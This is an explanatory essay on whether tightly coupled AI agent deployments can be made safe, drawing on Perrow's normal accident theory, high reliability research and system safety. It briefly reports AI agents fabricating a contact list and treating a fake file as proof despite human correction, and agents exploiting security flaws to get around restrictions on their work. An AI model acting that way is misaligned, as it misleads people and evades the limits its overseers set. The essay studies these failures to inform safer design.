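# Can tightly coupled AI deployments be made safe by better engineering, or must the coupling be loosened?

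## What tight coupling is and how AI deployments acquire it

The term "tight coupling" comes from the study of industrial accidents. Two parts of a system are tightly coupled when there is no slack, buffer or delay between them, so that what happens in one directly affects the other. Slack is spare time, capacity or stock that lets a system absorb a fault before it spreads, such as the goods on the shelf that keep a shop open when a delivery is late. Without slack, a small fault can become a cascade, a failure that spreads from part to part faster than anyone can step in.

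Writers on AI safety now use the term because companies connect AI models to one another and to payment systems, code and customer records. Since the 1980s, researchers have argued, at first about a nuclear power plant, over whether better engineering can make tightly coupled systems safe or whether the links must be loosened.

### Complexity and coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the idea of tight coupling in *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999), a book about high-risk technologies. He sorted systems along two dimensions, coupling and interactive complexity. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways its designers and operators did not plan for or cannot see. In one of the book's cases, a tanker on the Mississippi scraped a submerged wreck and began to leak oil. The gash happened to be where the tank met the pump room. Oil ran into the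 pump room, then past the seal around a shaft into the hot engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engine room, but the oil could get from one to the other because they were close together.

The opposite of a complex interaction is a linear one, which follows the expected sequence or is at least easy to see. Perrow stressed that most interactions in every system are linear, so complexity is a matter of degree.

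In a tightly coupled process, the steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, only one method achieves the goal, and there is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. Designers have to plan every buffer in advance, whereas people running a loosely coupled process can often improvise one.

Together the two dimensions give four kinds of system. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled. A university is also complex, but it is loosely coupled because a colleague can take an absent teacher's class and a dean can retract a mistaken decision. A railway is tightly coupled because a train cannot steer around a blocked track, but it is mostly linear because everyone can see what the trouble is. Most manufacturing is linear and loosely coupled, since half-finished goods can wait between stations. Only complex, tightly coupled systems combine hidden interactions with no time to work them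 out. A system's coupling can also change. By Perrow's account, air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were technically feasible.

### Three Mile Island and the system accident

The accident behind the theory happened at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at about 4 a.m. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* explains that the light showed only that the power used to open the valve was off. Cooling water escaped for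 2 hours and 22 minutes. No instrument measured the water level over the core, and a nearby tank looked dangerously full, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling water. Over half the core melted. The small release of radioactivity had no detectable effects on health.

In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow counted four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any of them alone, but they acted as they had been trained to and made things worse. Perrow called this a system accident, or normal accident, which is one caused by several failures interacting in a way nobody anticipated. He used "normal" to mean that the design makes such accidents inevitable, though he thought they were rare.

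Component failure accidents, in which one part breaks and the damage follows a path that anyone could have traced, are far more common than system accidents. When a dam gives way, for example, the consequences may be terrible and impossible to stop, but they are easy to explain. Perrow held that people could prevent accidents of this sort, and he put Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Challenger shuttle among the avoidable ones. Later writers have not always kept to his distinction. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) presents Chernobyl as a disaster that followed Perrow's outline, although he had said that it was not truly a system accident. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because engineers can respond to a component failure by improving the part that broke, but a system accident may have no single part to replace.

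### Five ways an AI deployment becomes coupled

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, planning a step, acting through software tools, observing the result and planning again. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report that Australia's industry department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, distinguishes agents from models that only answer prompts by this loop. Agents form a multi-agent system once one of them can affect what another does or knows.

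Suppose an insurer handles small claims for spoiled food with four agents. The intake agent reads the customer's invoice and fills in a record, the coverage agent checks the record against the policy, the fraud agent compares the claim with other claims, and the payment agent sends the money. In the most loosely coupled version of this chain, the agents run on models from different developers, each record waits in a queue overnight, and a clerk compares it with the invoice before any payment. The intake agent misreads the date on an Australian invoice, taking 04/03 (4 March) as 3 April. The customer's policy began on 1 April, so the error makes an uncovered loss look covered. The clerk notices that the dates differ and corrects the record in a few minutes.

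The insurer can tighten this chain in several ways, and each looks sensible when taken alone.

Handoffs, in which one agent passes work or information to the next, come first. The insurer removes the queue and lets the intake agent send a short prose summary directly to the coverage agent, which no longer receives the invoice. Reid and colleagues recommend structured handoffs, in which the sender fills in fixed fields such as policy number and incident date, because an empty or malformed field can stop the chain. That check would not catch the error here, because 3 April is a valid date. Passing the original invoice along with the record would at least give the later agents a chance to catch it.

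The insurer then moves all four agents to the same base model, which is cheaper to buy and maintain. This is model monoculture, in which many agents or organisations rely on one model and so tend to make the same mistakes. Even if the fraud agent now gets the invoice, it may misread the date just as the intake agent did, so its agreement is weak evidence that the date is right. This kind of common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail for one shared reason, can happen without any message between the agents. An update to the model can also change all four agents on the same day. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a fleet of coding agents on a shared model, where a bad update affects every agent at once and adding more agents does not average out the error. The example is theoretical and its numbers are illustrative,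 but the same reasoning applies to the insurer.

Perrow listed common-mode connections, his term for dependence on a shared part, under complexity, not coupling. A shared model arguably adds to both complexity and coupling, because it creates a link that is hard to see and an update can travel along that link without delay. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) combines the two, using "strong coupling" to describe agents that are too close and too similar.

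Agents can also affect one another through a shared environment, such as a file store, a calendar or a market. Suppose the insurer's agents share a claims history, which the fraud agent uses to estimate how many claims to expect on a given day. Invoices from a storm on 4 March are misdated and pile up under 3 April, when the weather was fine, so the fraud agent starts to flag honest claims from that day. The chain is now interactively complex as well as tightly coupled, because nobody planned a connection between the date on one customer's invoice and another customer's fraud score.

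Something close to this has happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. Reid and colleagues describe how OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and agents that found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list while humans repeatedly told them it didn't exist. The price has a similar role in a market, because each trader's orders move the price that all the others react to.

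Speed removes another kind of slack. After a storm, claims arrive faster than the clerk can read them, so the insurer has the clerk check a sample, and later only the rejections. Reid and colleagues call the general problem oversight saturation. Reviewers who face too many requests begin to trust the output and approve by reflex, often long before anything visibly fails. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls, the single actions that agents take through software. Some 73% appeared to have a human in the loop, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. These figures are rough because Claude, Anthropic's own model, made the classifications, and the data cover only Anthropic's traffic.

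Anthropic also found that new users of its coding agent let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users interrupted it more often, which suggests that they were still watching. But interrupting affects coupling differently from approving, because approval delays every action, while an interruption helps only if the person steps in before the consequences occur.

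Not all companies are moving towards less review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents either let agents make some changes to live systems with only automated checks or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July.

The last step is to make actions irreversible. If the insurer replaces a payment run that it can cancel until the evening with instant transfers, it can no longer stop a mistaken payment. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample irreversible, but that is still roughly 8,000 actions. The percentage is also a poor guide to any one deployment. A claims chain might make a hundred harmless lookups for each payment, so about 99% of its actions would be reversible even though every claim ends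 in a transfer that nobody can recall.

With all these changes, the misread date leads to a wrong payment within minutes. If a model update caused the misreading, the same thing happens to every invoice with an ambiguous date.

Real insurers are at different points along this path, and they largely choose how tight such a chain becomes. Allianz launched a chain of seven agents for spoiled-food claims in Australia in July 2025. According to its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the agents finish in under five minutes, and the process then stops for a human to make the payment decision. By contrast, Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that the company's German pet insurance business processed 49.7% of claims with full automation in 2025 and sent cases on which the system was uncertain to human experts.

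### How coupled AI deployments are today

In January 2023 Bianchi and colleagues judged that AI models were highly complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another. That would put AI models in the same category as universities, which are complex but loosely coupled. Bianchi and colleagues expected the coupling to tighten as companies combined models, and suggested a confirmation screen before consequential actions as one way to keep it loose.

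By mid-2026 agents were in commercial use across most industries, but Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely design them to coordinate with one another. Companies that use several agents in sequence usually rely on discrete handoffs, often with only one agent active at a time and the full original context passed along. The main exception is coding, where a lead agent commonly starts several workers in parallel. These findings come from conversations with a selection of firms, mostly ones concerned about their reputations and regulators, and may miss less cautious users. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that some multi-agent systems already ran on their own for hours.

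So only a minority of deployments have many agents constantly exchanging messages. Coupling seems further along in less visible forms, where agents work in shared documents and codebases, run on the same few models, or outpace their reviewers. Organizations also have a steady reason to link agents directly. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier Gradient Institute study (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a new employee, who creates work for a personnel agent, an IT agent and a payroll agent. Each department automates its own part first, and connecting the parts is the obvious next saving.

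### What counts as engineering

Much of the dispute over remedies is about what counts as engineering. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only engineering solution he considered was redundancy, meaning extra parts or checkers that take over or raise an alarm when one fails. They share his doubts about redundancy. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that designers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But they count many other measures as engineering, including safer materials, interlocks, removing needless complexity, and decoupling, which is any change that makes a fault reach other parts more slowly, more weakly or not at all.

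Perrow recommended decoupling as well. In his encyclopedia entry, he proposes redesigning some dangerous systems to be more linear and more loosely coupled, and complains that pools of spent fuel are put on top of reactors without any engineering need. He and his critics therefore agree on more than their conclusions suggest.

In the narrow sense, "engineering alone" thus means better parts, tests and safeguards, with the links left as they are. For the insurer, that could be a more accurate date reader or a second fraud agent. In the broad sense, it means any change of design, including the overnight queue and the clerk. If engineers may loosen the system, the claim that engineering can make it safe is much easier to defend, and the difficulty becomes what the looser design gives up. Dulac and colleagues write that designers choose tight coupling because it often brings more function and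 efficiency, though simpler, decoupled designs can usually reach the same basic goals. The real disagreement is about the narrow sense.

There are three main views on whether tightly coupled systems can be made safe. Perrow and his followers hold that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have accidents that no safeguard can rule out. Advocates of good organisation and of system safety hold that people can foresee and prevent whole classes of these accidents. System safety is the discipline of identifying hazards and then working out the constraints that prevent them. Others expect faults to keep occurring whatever anyone does, and would loosen the coupling so that each failure stays small.

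## The view that some accidents cannot be engineered away

After the Three Mile Island accident, the nuclear industry started a new training programme, and engineers modified plants from the same manufacturer. In *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), Perrow called these steps useful but minor. By his reasoning, the next system accident would involve a different combination of failures, so repairing the parts that failed last time would do little to prevent it.

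### Perrow's argument

Over the next two decades, Perrow built this reasoning into a general argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. Every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment.
2. In an interactively complex system, small failures occasionally combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand in time.
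3. Tight coupling lets the combined failure spread before anyone can isolate the failed parts or stop the process.
4. Safeguards are parts too, so adding them makes the system more complex and creates new ways for failures to combine.
5. Operators need central control to cope with tight coupling and local freedom to cope with complexity, and these needs conflict.
6. Therefore, a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will eventually have a system accident, however hard people try to prevent one.

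This view depends heavily on its claims about safeguards and control, because someone could accept that failures combine and spread and still expect more safety equipment or better organisation to solve the problem.

The first minutes at Three Mile Island illustrate why a combination of failures can be hard to understand. Ohio University's *Book Review* of Perrow's work describes how emergency pumps started when the main ones stopped, but valves that workers had left closed after maintenance two days earlier blocked the flow. An operator confirmed that the pumps were running. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have revealed the closed valves. All four of the accident's failures occurred within the first thirteen seconds, but the staff took eight minutes to find the closed valves.

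In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow explained why control of a tightly coupled system is hard to assign. The processes move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system, so they need the power to act at once. But only people close to the work can make sense of an odd interaction between small failures. In the insurer's claims chain, for example, a clerk with an invoice in hand can notice a misread date, but only someone with authority over all four agents can stop a sudden surge of wrong payments. If the clerk has to ask head office before holding a payment, the money may be gone before the answer comes. But head office no longer knows how its system works if every clerk can change the agents. Perrow saw no clear solution except massive redesign, which would make the system less efficient.

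### Which technologies to give up

Perrow sorted risky technologies into three groups by weighing their potential for catastrophe against their benefits and the cost of alternatives. He would have abandoned nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricted marine transport and genetic engineering, and tolerated chemical plants, aviation and mining with modest improvements.

By 2001 Perrow had become more worried about chemical plants, partly because of Bhopal. In *Accidents, Normal* he listed them with nuclear plants and biological weapons among the systems that needed stronger measures. Governments could make owners bear the cost of accidents, require smaller or more loosely coupled operations, move plants away from cities, or close some of them. He thought risks to a system's own operators might be bearable, risks to bystanders less so, and risks to future generations least of all.

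These measures cost money, which is one reason owners resist them. According to Perrow, US companies took a small, fairly safe reactor design from the navy and enlarged it to an unsafe size to make electricity more cheaply. Canada's reactors were reportedly more forgiving but much less efficient.

### What "inevitable" means

Perrow compared a normal accident to death, which is normal even though it happens to each of us only once. The comparison does not indicate how long a system is likely to run before its accident.

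Suppose that a system has a 1% chance of a system accident each year, and that the years are independent. The chance of running for 100 years without an accident is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one accident is about 63%. The result is the same for ten such systems that each run for ten years, so engineers often count in system-years.

If the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100, the chance of an accident in 100 system-years is only about 1%. Accidents are inevitable at either rate, in the sense that the probability approaches 100% as the years add up. But a single plant run for 40 years has a 33% chance of an accident at the higher rate and a 0.4% chance at the lower one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites Shrivastava and colleagues' verdict that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes",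 because the accident may lie far beyond the system's working life.

That objection is weaker when many copies of a product are in use. If 10,000 companies each ran a deployment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, they would average one accident a year between them.

Perrow's theory does not give a yearly accident rate. The essay *Perrow's `System Accidents'* explains that this is partly because complexity and coupling are standing conditions, while something has to set off an accident. How often that happens depends on how often small failures occur, and maintenance, training and testing can all reduce their number. Perrow accepted this, since he blamed production pressure for multiplying small failures. Even if his argument is sound, better engineering in the narrow sense can therefore postpone a system accident, perhaps for a very long time.

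A clean record is also weak evidence of safety when a technology is new. According to Ohio University's review, the nuclear industry had about 500 reactor-years of experience at the time of Three Mile Island, but fewer than 35 with plants of that size. If each reactor had a 1% chance of an accident per year, 35 reactor-years would still pass without one about 70% of the time.

An inevitable accident does not have to be a catastrophe. After Bhopal, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. They did not become disasters on Bhopal's scale because other conditions were missing, such as wind in the wrong direction or a crowded neighbourhood without warning. The Flixborough chemical plant in England exploded in 1974 on a Saturday, when few workers were there.

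### Why more safeguards may not help

Engineers usually compensate for unreliable parts by adding redundancy. Suppose the insurer has two checkers, each of which misses 1% of bad claims. If their failures are independent, the probability that both miss a given bad claim is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures have a cause that affects both, such as a smudged invoice or a fault in a shared base model. These common-cause failures make both checkers fail in 0.1% of cases. Each checker also fails for its own reasons in 0.9% of cases, and the probability that both do so at once is 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The total probability that both fail is 0.001081, or about once in 900 cases, roughly eleven times the rate in the first calculation.

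| Checkers | All fail together if failures are independent | All fail together if a tenth of failures have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

The second checker is still worth having, but a third with the same weakness adds almost nothing. Making the checkers less alike works better. If only 1% of their failures had a shared cause, two checkers would fail together about once in 5,000 cases. Making AI checkers this different may be hard, because different language models often make the same mistakes.

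In practice, nobody knows the shared fraction in advance. Watson and Edwards (1979) reviewed the literature on redundant safety systems in nuclear plants and found that engineers generally had difficulty assessing it.

The calculation shows only that extra checkers can be useless. Perrow made the stronger claim that they can do harm. In *Normal Accidents* he drew on E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety*, who blamed common-mode failures on the complexity of reactor designs. Engineers had often added that complexity to prevent such failures.

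A safeguard caused a partial fuel meltdown at the Fermi reactor. The designers feared that molten fuel could collect at the bottom of the vessel after a meltdown and restart the chain reaction. They installed cone-shaped guides to spread the fuel out, with thin zirconium liners on top, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. On 5 October 1966, radiation alarms went off while the reactor was at about 30% of full power. A piece of the zirconium had come loose and blocked 97% of the coolant flow to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted (Touran 2022).

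A liner meant to limit a meltdown therefore caused one, but the accident may have been avoidable. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, writes in *Meltdown Proof* that the liners were unnecessary and that the staff had had warnings. In June and August, workers measured coolant temperatures up to nearly 50% higher at some assemblies than at others. They moved the assemblies around to see whether that would help, but didn't find the cause until after the meltdown. The designers could also have left the liners out, which fits Dulac and colleagues' objection that redundancy is not the only safeguard.

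People who check one another's work can cause further problems. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that hiring more guards could make nuclear sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three mechanisms: guards can share an error, they can leave the work to one another, and managers who feel safer can take greater risks. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of the three. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards as spare parts that have no effect on one another, and thought the same applied to almost any safety-critical job. The insurer's clerk, for instance, may read less carefully after learning that a second agent has checked the claim.

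### False alarms in the US nuclear forces

*The Limits of Safety* (1993) is the main historical extension of Perrow's normal accident theory. In it, Sagan studied accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces, which seemed to have everything an organisation needs to be safe, including backup systems, strict discipline and strong reasons to learn from mistakes. According to Robertson's review, Sagan compared how well Perrow's theory and its main rival, high reliability theory, fitted the events of the Cuban missile crisis, the early warning system and the crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule in Greenland. He then used later events, such as the nuclear alert of 1973, to see whether the military had learned from earlier errors.

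The Thule case resembles the Fermi accident. The bomber was circling as a backup, so that if commanders suddenly lost contact with the radar base, its crew could tell them whether the cause was an attack or a technical fault. If the bomber had crashed into the base instead of nearby, the resulting loss of contact might have looked like an attack.

Sagan concluded that normal accident theory fitted the record better. He added two explanations, which Perrow welcomed: people in organisations can handle only so much information, and groups within them protect their own interests. As a result, training was often ineffective and lessons from accidents went unlearned. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces his judgement that the nuclear forces had done better than anyone should reasonably have expected, and that their problems came from "the inherent limits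 of organizational safety".

*An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* reads the record differently. It counts a few false alarms and alerts in about 50 years, none of which led to a loss, and attributes this mostly to the very conservative engineering of the command systems. The lack of an accidental war can't show which reading is right, because even with a risk of 1% a year, the chance of getting through 50 years would have been about 60%. Sagan's near misses are more informative because they show how backups and warnings behaved under strain, but in each of them, too, something or someone stopped the sequence.

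### The argument applied to AI

In *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, Maas (2018) applied the theory to AI before companies had deployed language-model agents. Maas judged that many AI applications might be even more prone to system accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Machine-learning models are opaque, so developers can neither prove how a model will behave nor test every situation it will meet. Opacity also makes near misses hard to recognise, so operators may get few warnings. Because the systems act so fast, a person who is only watching may see an error too late to stop it.

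Maas expected human incentives to make this worse. A team with a deadline may not report a small anomaly, and a company may keep an incident secret to protect its design. Competition adds to the danger, above all in war, where data are unreliable, opponents try to deceive the system, and speed is an advantage. Maas warned of a "flash war", in which rival systems escalate a conflict by reacting to each other.

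Like Perrow, Maas argues that safeguards such as monitors, automatic fail-safes and tripwires add parts that can fail unnoticed, and that operators may trust the safeguards too much. Williams and Yampolskiy raise a similar concern about tools that explain what an AI system is doing. They point out that a misleading explanation can delay diagnosis of a fault more than a bare error message would, but they still think such tools are worth building.

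Maas allowed two exceptions. Risks may be manageable where human organisations carry out an AI system's decisions slowly, as courts do with sentencing recommendations, because staff have time to spot errors. Risks may also be lower in fields such as healthcare and transport, where everyone involved wants safe operation and has reason to share lessons. The first exception holds only while people keep reviewing the decisions, and a company can lose that protection without deciding to, as in the example of the insurer's clerk.

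Bianchi and colleagues added two properties, availability and incompleteness, to Perrow's complexity and coupling, and called the result ACCI. Availability means that anyone can download a model and run it on ordinary hardware, whereas few organisations can build a reactor. Incompleteness means that AI systems work only up to a certain level of accuracy and may fail in a new setting. In terms of Perrow's argument, availability increases the number of system-years and incompleteness makes failures of the parts more common. Accidents therefore become more frequent, but not harder to foresee.

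Bianchi and colleagues are less convincing on complexity. They cite the 175 billion parameters of OpenAI's GPT-3 model, but Perrow wrote that a complex system need not have advanced technology or many components. An opaque model that drafts a letter for a clerk to read is hard to understand, but the process around it is linear. In one of their own examples, children used a voice assistant to order toys without their parents' knowledge. That was a foreseeable result of connecting a microphone to a credit card and required no mysterious interaction.

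Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, describes something closer to a true system accident in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). Hochstein is responding to a proposal by Boris Tane, who founded a company in this field, that AI agents should respond first when software breaks and call a human only if they cannot fix it. Hochstein treats such agents as a control system. A controller has to be complex to deal with many kinds of trouble, but its complexity makes the whole system harder for people to understand.

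Hochstein expects agents to fix many problems. The danger is that they may try to fix one they can't and make it worse. People would then have to work out both the original fault and what the agents have done to it, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. Hochstein also expects more capable models to be harder to predict, and gives the example of OpenAI agents that used previously unknown security flaws to get around restrictions on their work.

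This scenario is a forecast, not a report of an actual outage. It also depends on a company choosing to let agents change live systems without asking. The company could instead let them investigate and propose repairs while a person decides whether to carry them out, but recovery would then be slower for the many faults that the agents would have fixed correctly.

Neither Maas nor Bianchi and colleagues recommended giving up AI. Maas noted that AI is easier to reconfigure than a nuclear plant. Maas suggested limiting its speed and autonomy in unfamiliar settings, using a variety of designs, and sharing incident reports, but called these ideas largely speculative.

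### Can anyone identify such systems in advance?

Perrow's advice is useful only if people can tell that a system is complex and tightly coupled before it has an accident. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, argues that the concepts are too poorly defined for this. Perrow placed technologies on his chart by judgement rather than measurement, so hindsight can affect how a system is classified. After an accident, an investigator can find unexpected interactions in almost any system. If a system runs safely for decades, a defender of the theory can say that it must have been loosely coupled.

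Experts can easily disagree about whether a system is complex and tightly coupled, as they do about air traffic control. Researchers who study high reliability organisations presented it as a complex, tightly coupled system with very few accidents, and so as evidence against Perrow. Dulac and colleagues reply, with good reason, that it is neither, because controllers divide the sky into separate sectors and keep aircraft far apart.

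Hopkins also objects that the theory covers very few accidents, has little relevance to policy, and becomes a different theory once writers add organisational interests and power to it, as Sagan did. In *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, Hopkins (2001) disputes that even the theory's original case was a normal accident and attributes it to management failures. Some of Perrow's own evidence supports this explanation. Most of the failures were not new, and he wrote that people at the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents.

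The most direct attempt to test the theory comes from the oil industry. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), Frederick Wolf noted that there had been very few tests since Perrow's book came out, and developed a statistical one. In *Normal accident theory validated* (2002), he examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. He used each refinery's resources as a factor associated with coupling, since a plant with few resources has little slack, and measured reliability by accidental releases of hazardous substances. Resources and releases were related (p = .01). If there were no real relationship, a link at least this strong would appear by chance in about one sample in a hundred.

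Wolf concluded that tight coupling can result from budget decisions as well as from the production process. This is useful because managers can reverse a budget cut more easily than redesign a refinery. But it is too strong to say that Wolf validated Perrow's theory. The outcome Wolf measured, the release of hazardous substances, includes many ordinary component failures, such as a single corroded pipe. A poorly funded refinery would probably have more of those too, so the same correlation would appear even if Perrow were wrong about unforeseen interactions.

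Defenders of the theory can answer that its terms, though vague, can be checked before an accident happens. Perrow listed signs of interactive complexity and tight coupling that an inspector can look for, such as whether operators rely on indirect information and whether a step can wait. He also did not apply the theory to every disaster, and he judged that Chernobyl fell outside it. These points fairly answer the charge that the theory can explain anything, but excluding such disasters supports Hopkins's complaint that it explains few accidents.

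The year 2000 offered a rare chance to test Perrow's theory in advance. Many people feared that computers would misread the new date and that the failures would spread around the world. Some cash machines, power plants and other systems did fail, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow credited much of this to repairs made beforehand, and also admitted that the world was "not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". He concluded that his theory suited single systems, such as one plant or one aircraft, better than the loose connections between them.

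Coupling is probably easier to measure than complexity in an AI deployment. The insurer can work out how long each claim can wait, count the payments it cannot recall and check whether a clerk could take over from an agent. Complexity is harder to measure because it consists partly of interactions that nobody has thought of. The insurer can list shared models, shared files and feedback loops, but the list would include the link between misread dates and fraud scores only if someone had already noticed it.

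## The view that engineering and good organisation can prevent them

Many of Perrow's critics accept that nobody can list every way a complex system might go wrong, but they deny that safety depends on such a list. Researchers who study organisations point to crews that catch trouble early, whatever its cause. Safety engineers start from the harm they want to avoid and design the system to stay out of the states that lead to it. Some computer scientists prove mathematically that a program can never do certain things.

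### High reliability organisations

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed likely to have disastrous accidents but did not have them. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. They came to call these high reliability organisations, meaning ones that run hazardous operations for long periods with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) gave as examples US air traffic control, the power grid of a Californian utility, and flight operations on the US Navy's aircraft carriers.

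A carrier's crew lands jets on a short, moving runway, close to fuel and live weapons. Almost the whole crew changes every forty months, and no manual describes the entire operation. Each jet stops by hooking a cable stretched across the deck. Four machines control the cables, and the crew must set each one for the aircraft's weight. Too high a setting can pull the hook off the jet, and too low a setting can let the jet roll into the sea. Separate teams in different compartments set the machines by hand, while up to a dozen other people listen in for anything unusual. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had completed 250,000 such landings, with about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years.

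This redundancy seems to have worked. The separate compartments probably help, because they make it hard for one mistake to affect all four machines. The crew also knows exactly which error to look for, which is not true of the surprising interactions that worried Perrow.

The carriers also offer an answer to Perrow's claim that operators cannot have both central control and local freedom. Formal rank governs the ship, but even the most junior sailor on deck has a duty to stop flights without asking anyone if they see a danger. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong. *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts's later history of the research, describes a similar pattern across the organisations. Managers make routine decisions, but in an emergency whoever knows most decides, regardless of rank. The insurer could copy this by letting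 any clerk stop all payments without first calling head office.

These practices need slack. Rochlin and colleagues found that some units on a carrier normally work below capacity so that they can take over if another unit fails. Training also takes time. When the Navy cut two weeks from one carrier's preparation to save money, the crew had to finish its training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

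The main weakness of this research is its choice of cases. The researchers picked organisations with good records and then looked for what they had in common. Other organisations may have followed the same practices and had accidents anyway. Roberts acknowledges that most work in the field still selects its cases this way. It is also hard to tell which practices matter. Roberts retells an army legend about a gun crew in which one soldier always stood aside with his fist clenched while the others fired. Nobody knew why until a veteran explained that the soldier was holding the horses, which the army no longer used. Roberts suspects that high reliability organisations also keep practices that no longer serve a purpose. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a case study of air traffic control, also reports a gap between the theory and practice.

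### High reliability with AI on the team

*Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) applies the theory of high reliability organisations to AI. Following Weick and others, it lists five habits of these organisations. They study every failure and near miss, seek several explanations for any odd event, and always have a few people who know the current state of the whole operation. They also practise improvising and let anyone raise an alarm and halt the work.

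Dietterich proposes that people and AI systems form teams with the same habits. An AI system on such a team would watch for anomalies in its own behaviour and its surroundings, combine several different models, and pass a problem to the right person when it lacks the expertise. The insurer's chain goes against the advice to combine different models, since all four of its agents share one base model.

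Dietterich also argues that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation cannot be reliable. In 15 deployments of face recognition at public events, the South Wales police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants but had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich thinks a police force could handle this if staff checked every match, but an officer in an armed confrontation could not check a match from a body camera. Dietterich does not put it this way, but the two cases differ in coupling, because the same alarm is much more dangerous when there is no time to check it before responding.

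A more doubtful proposal is that AI should monitor the human team for overconfidence or complacency and have the power to halt operations. Perrow's objection to safeguards applies, because such a monitor is another part that can fail. Its false alarms would be tolerable only where stopping is safe.

### Starting from the harm

System safety treats safety as a property of the whole system. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes safety from reliability, which is the probability that a part does what its specification requires. For example, a chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning people who live nearby.

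Their main example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during the descent, the movement produced false signals, as engineers knew it would. The software treated these signals as a landing and shut down the engines. The spacecraft crashed, although every part, including the software, had worked as specified. More reliable legs or software would not have prevented the crash, because the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

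A similar gap can open between organisations. Dulac and colleagues describe a water contamination accident in Walkerton, Canada, in which 2,400 people fell ill and seven died. The government had closed its water-testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that replaced it had no duty to report bacteria to the responsible ministries, so officials lost information they needed. In system safety, every person or machine that controls a process needs an accurate picture of the process's current state, and many accidents happen when that picture is wrong.

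The method has four steps, which a cabinet of high-voltage equipment can illustrate:

1. Define the losses, which are the outcomes that nobody will accept. Here, the loss is the electrocution of a technician.
2. Find the hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss. The hazard is that the power is on while the door is open.
3. Turn each hazard into a constraint. The power must never be on while the door is open.
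4. Design controls that enforce the constraint, and feedback that shows whether they work. A switch in the door could cut the power, and a regular test could confirm that it does.

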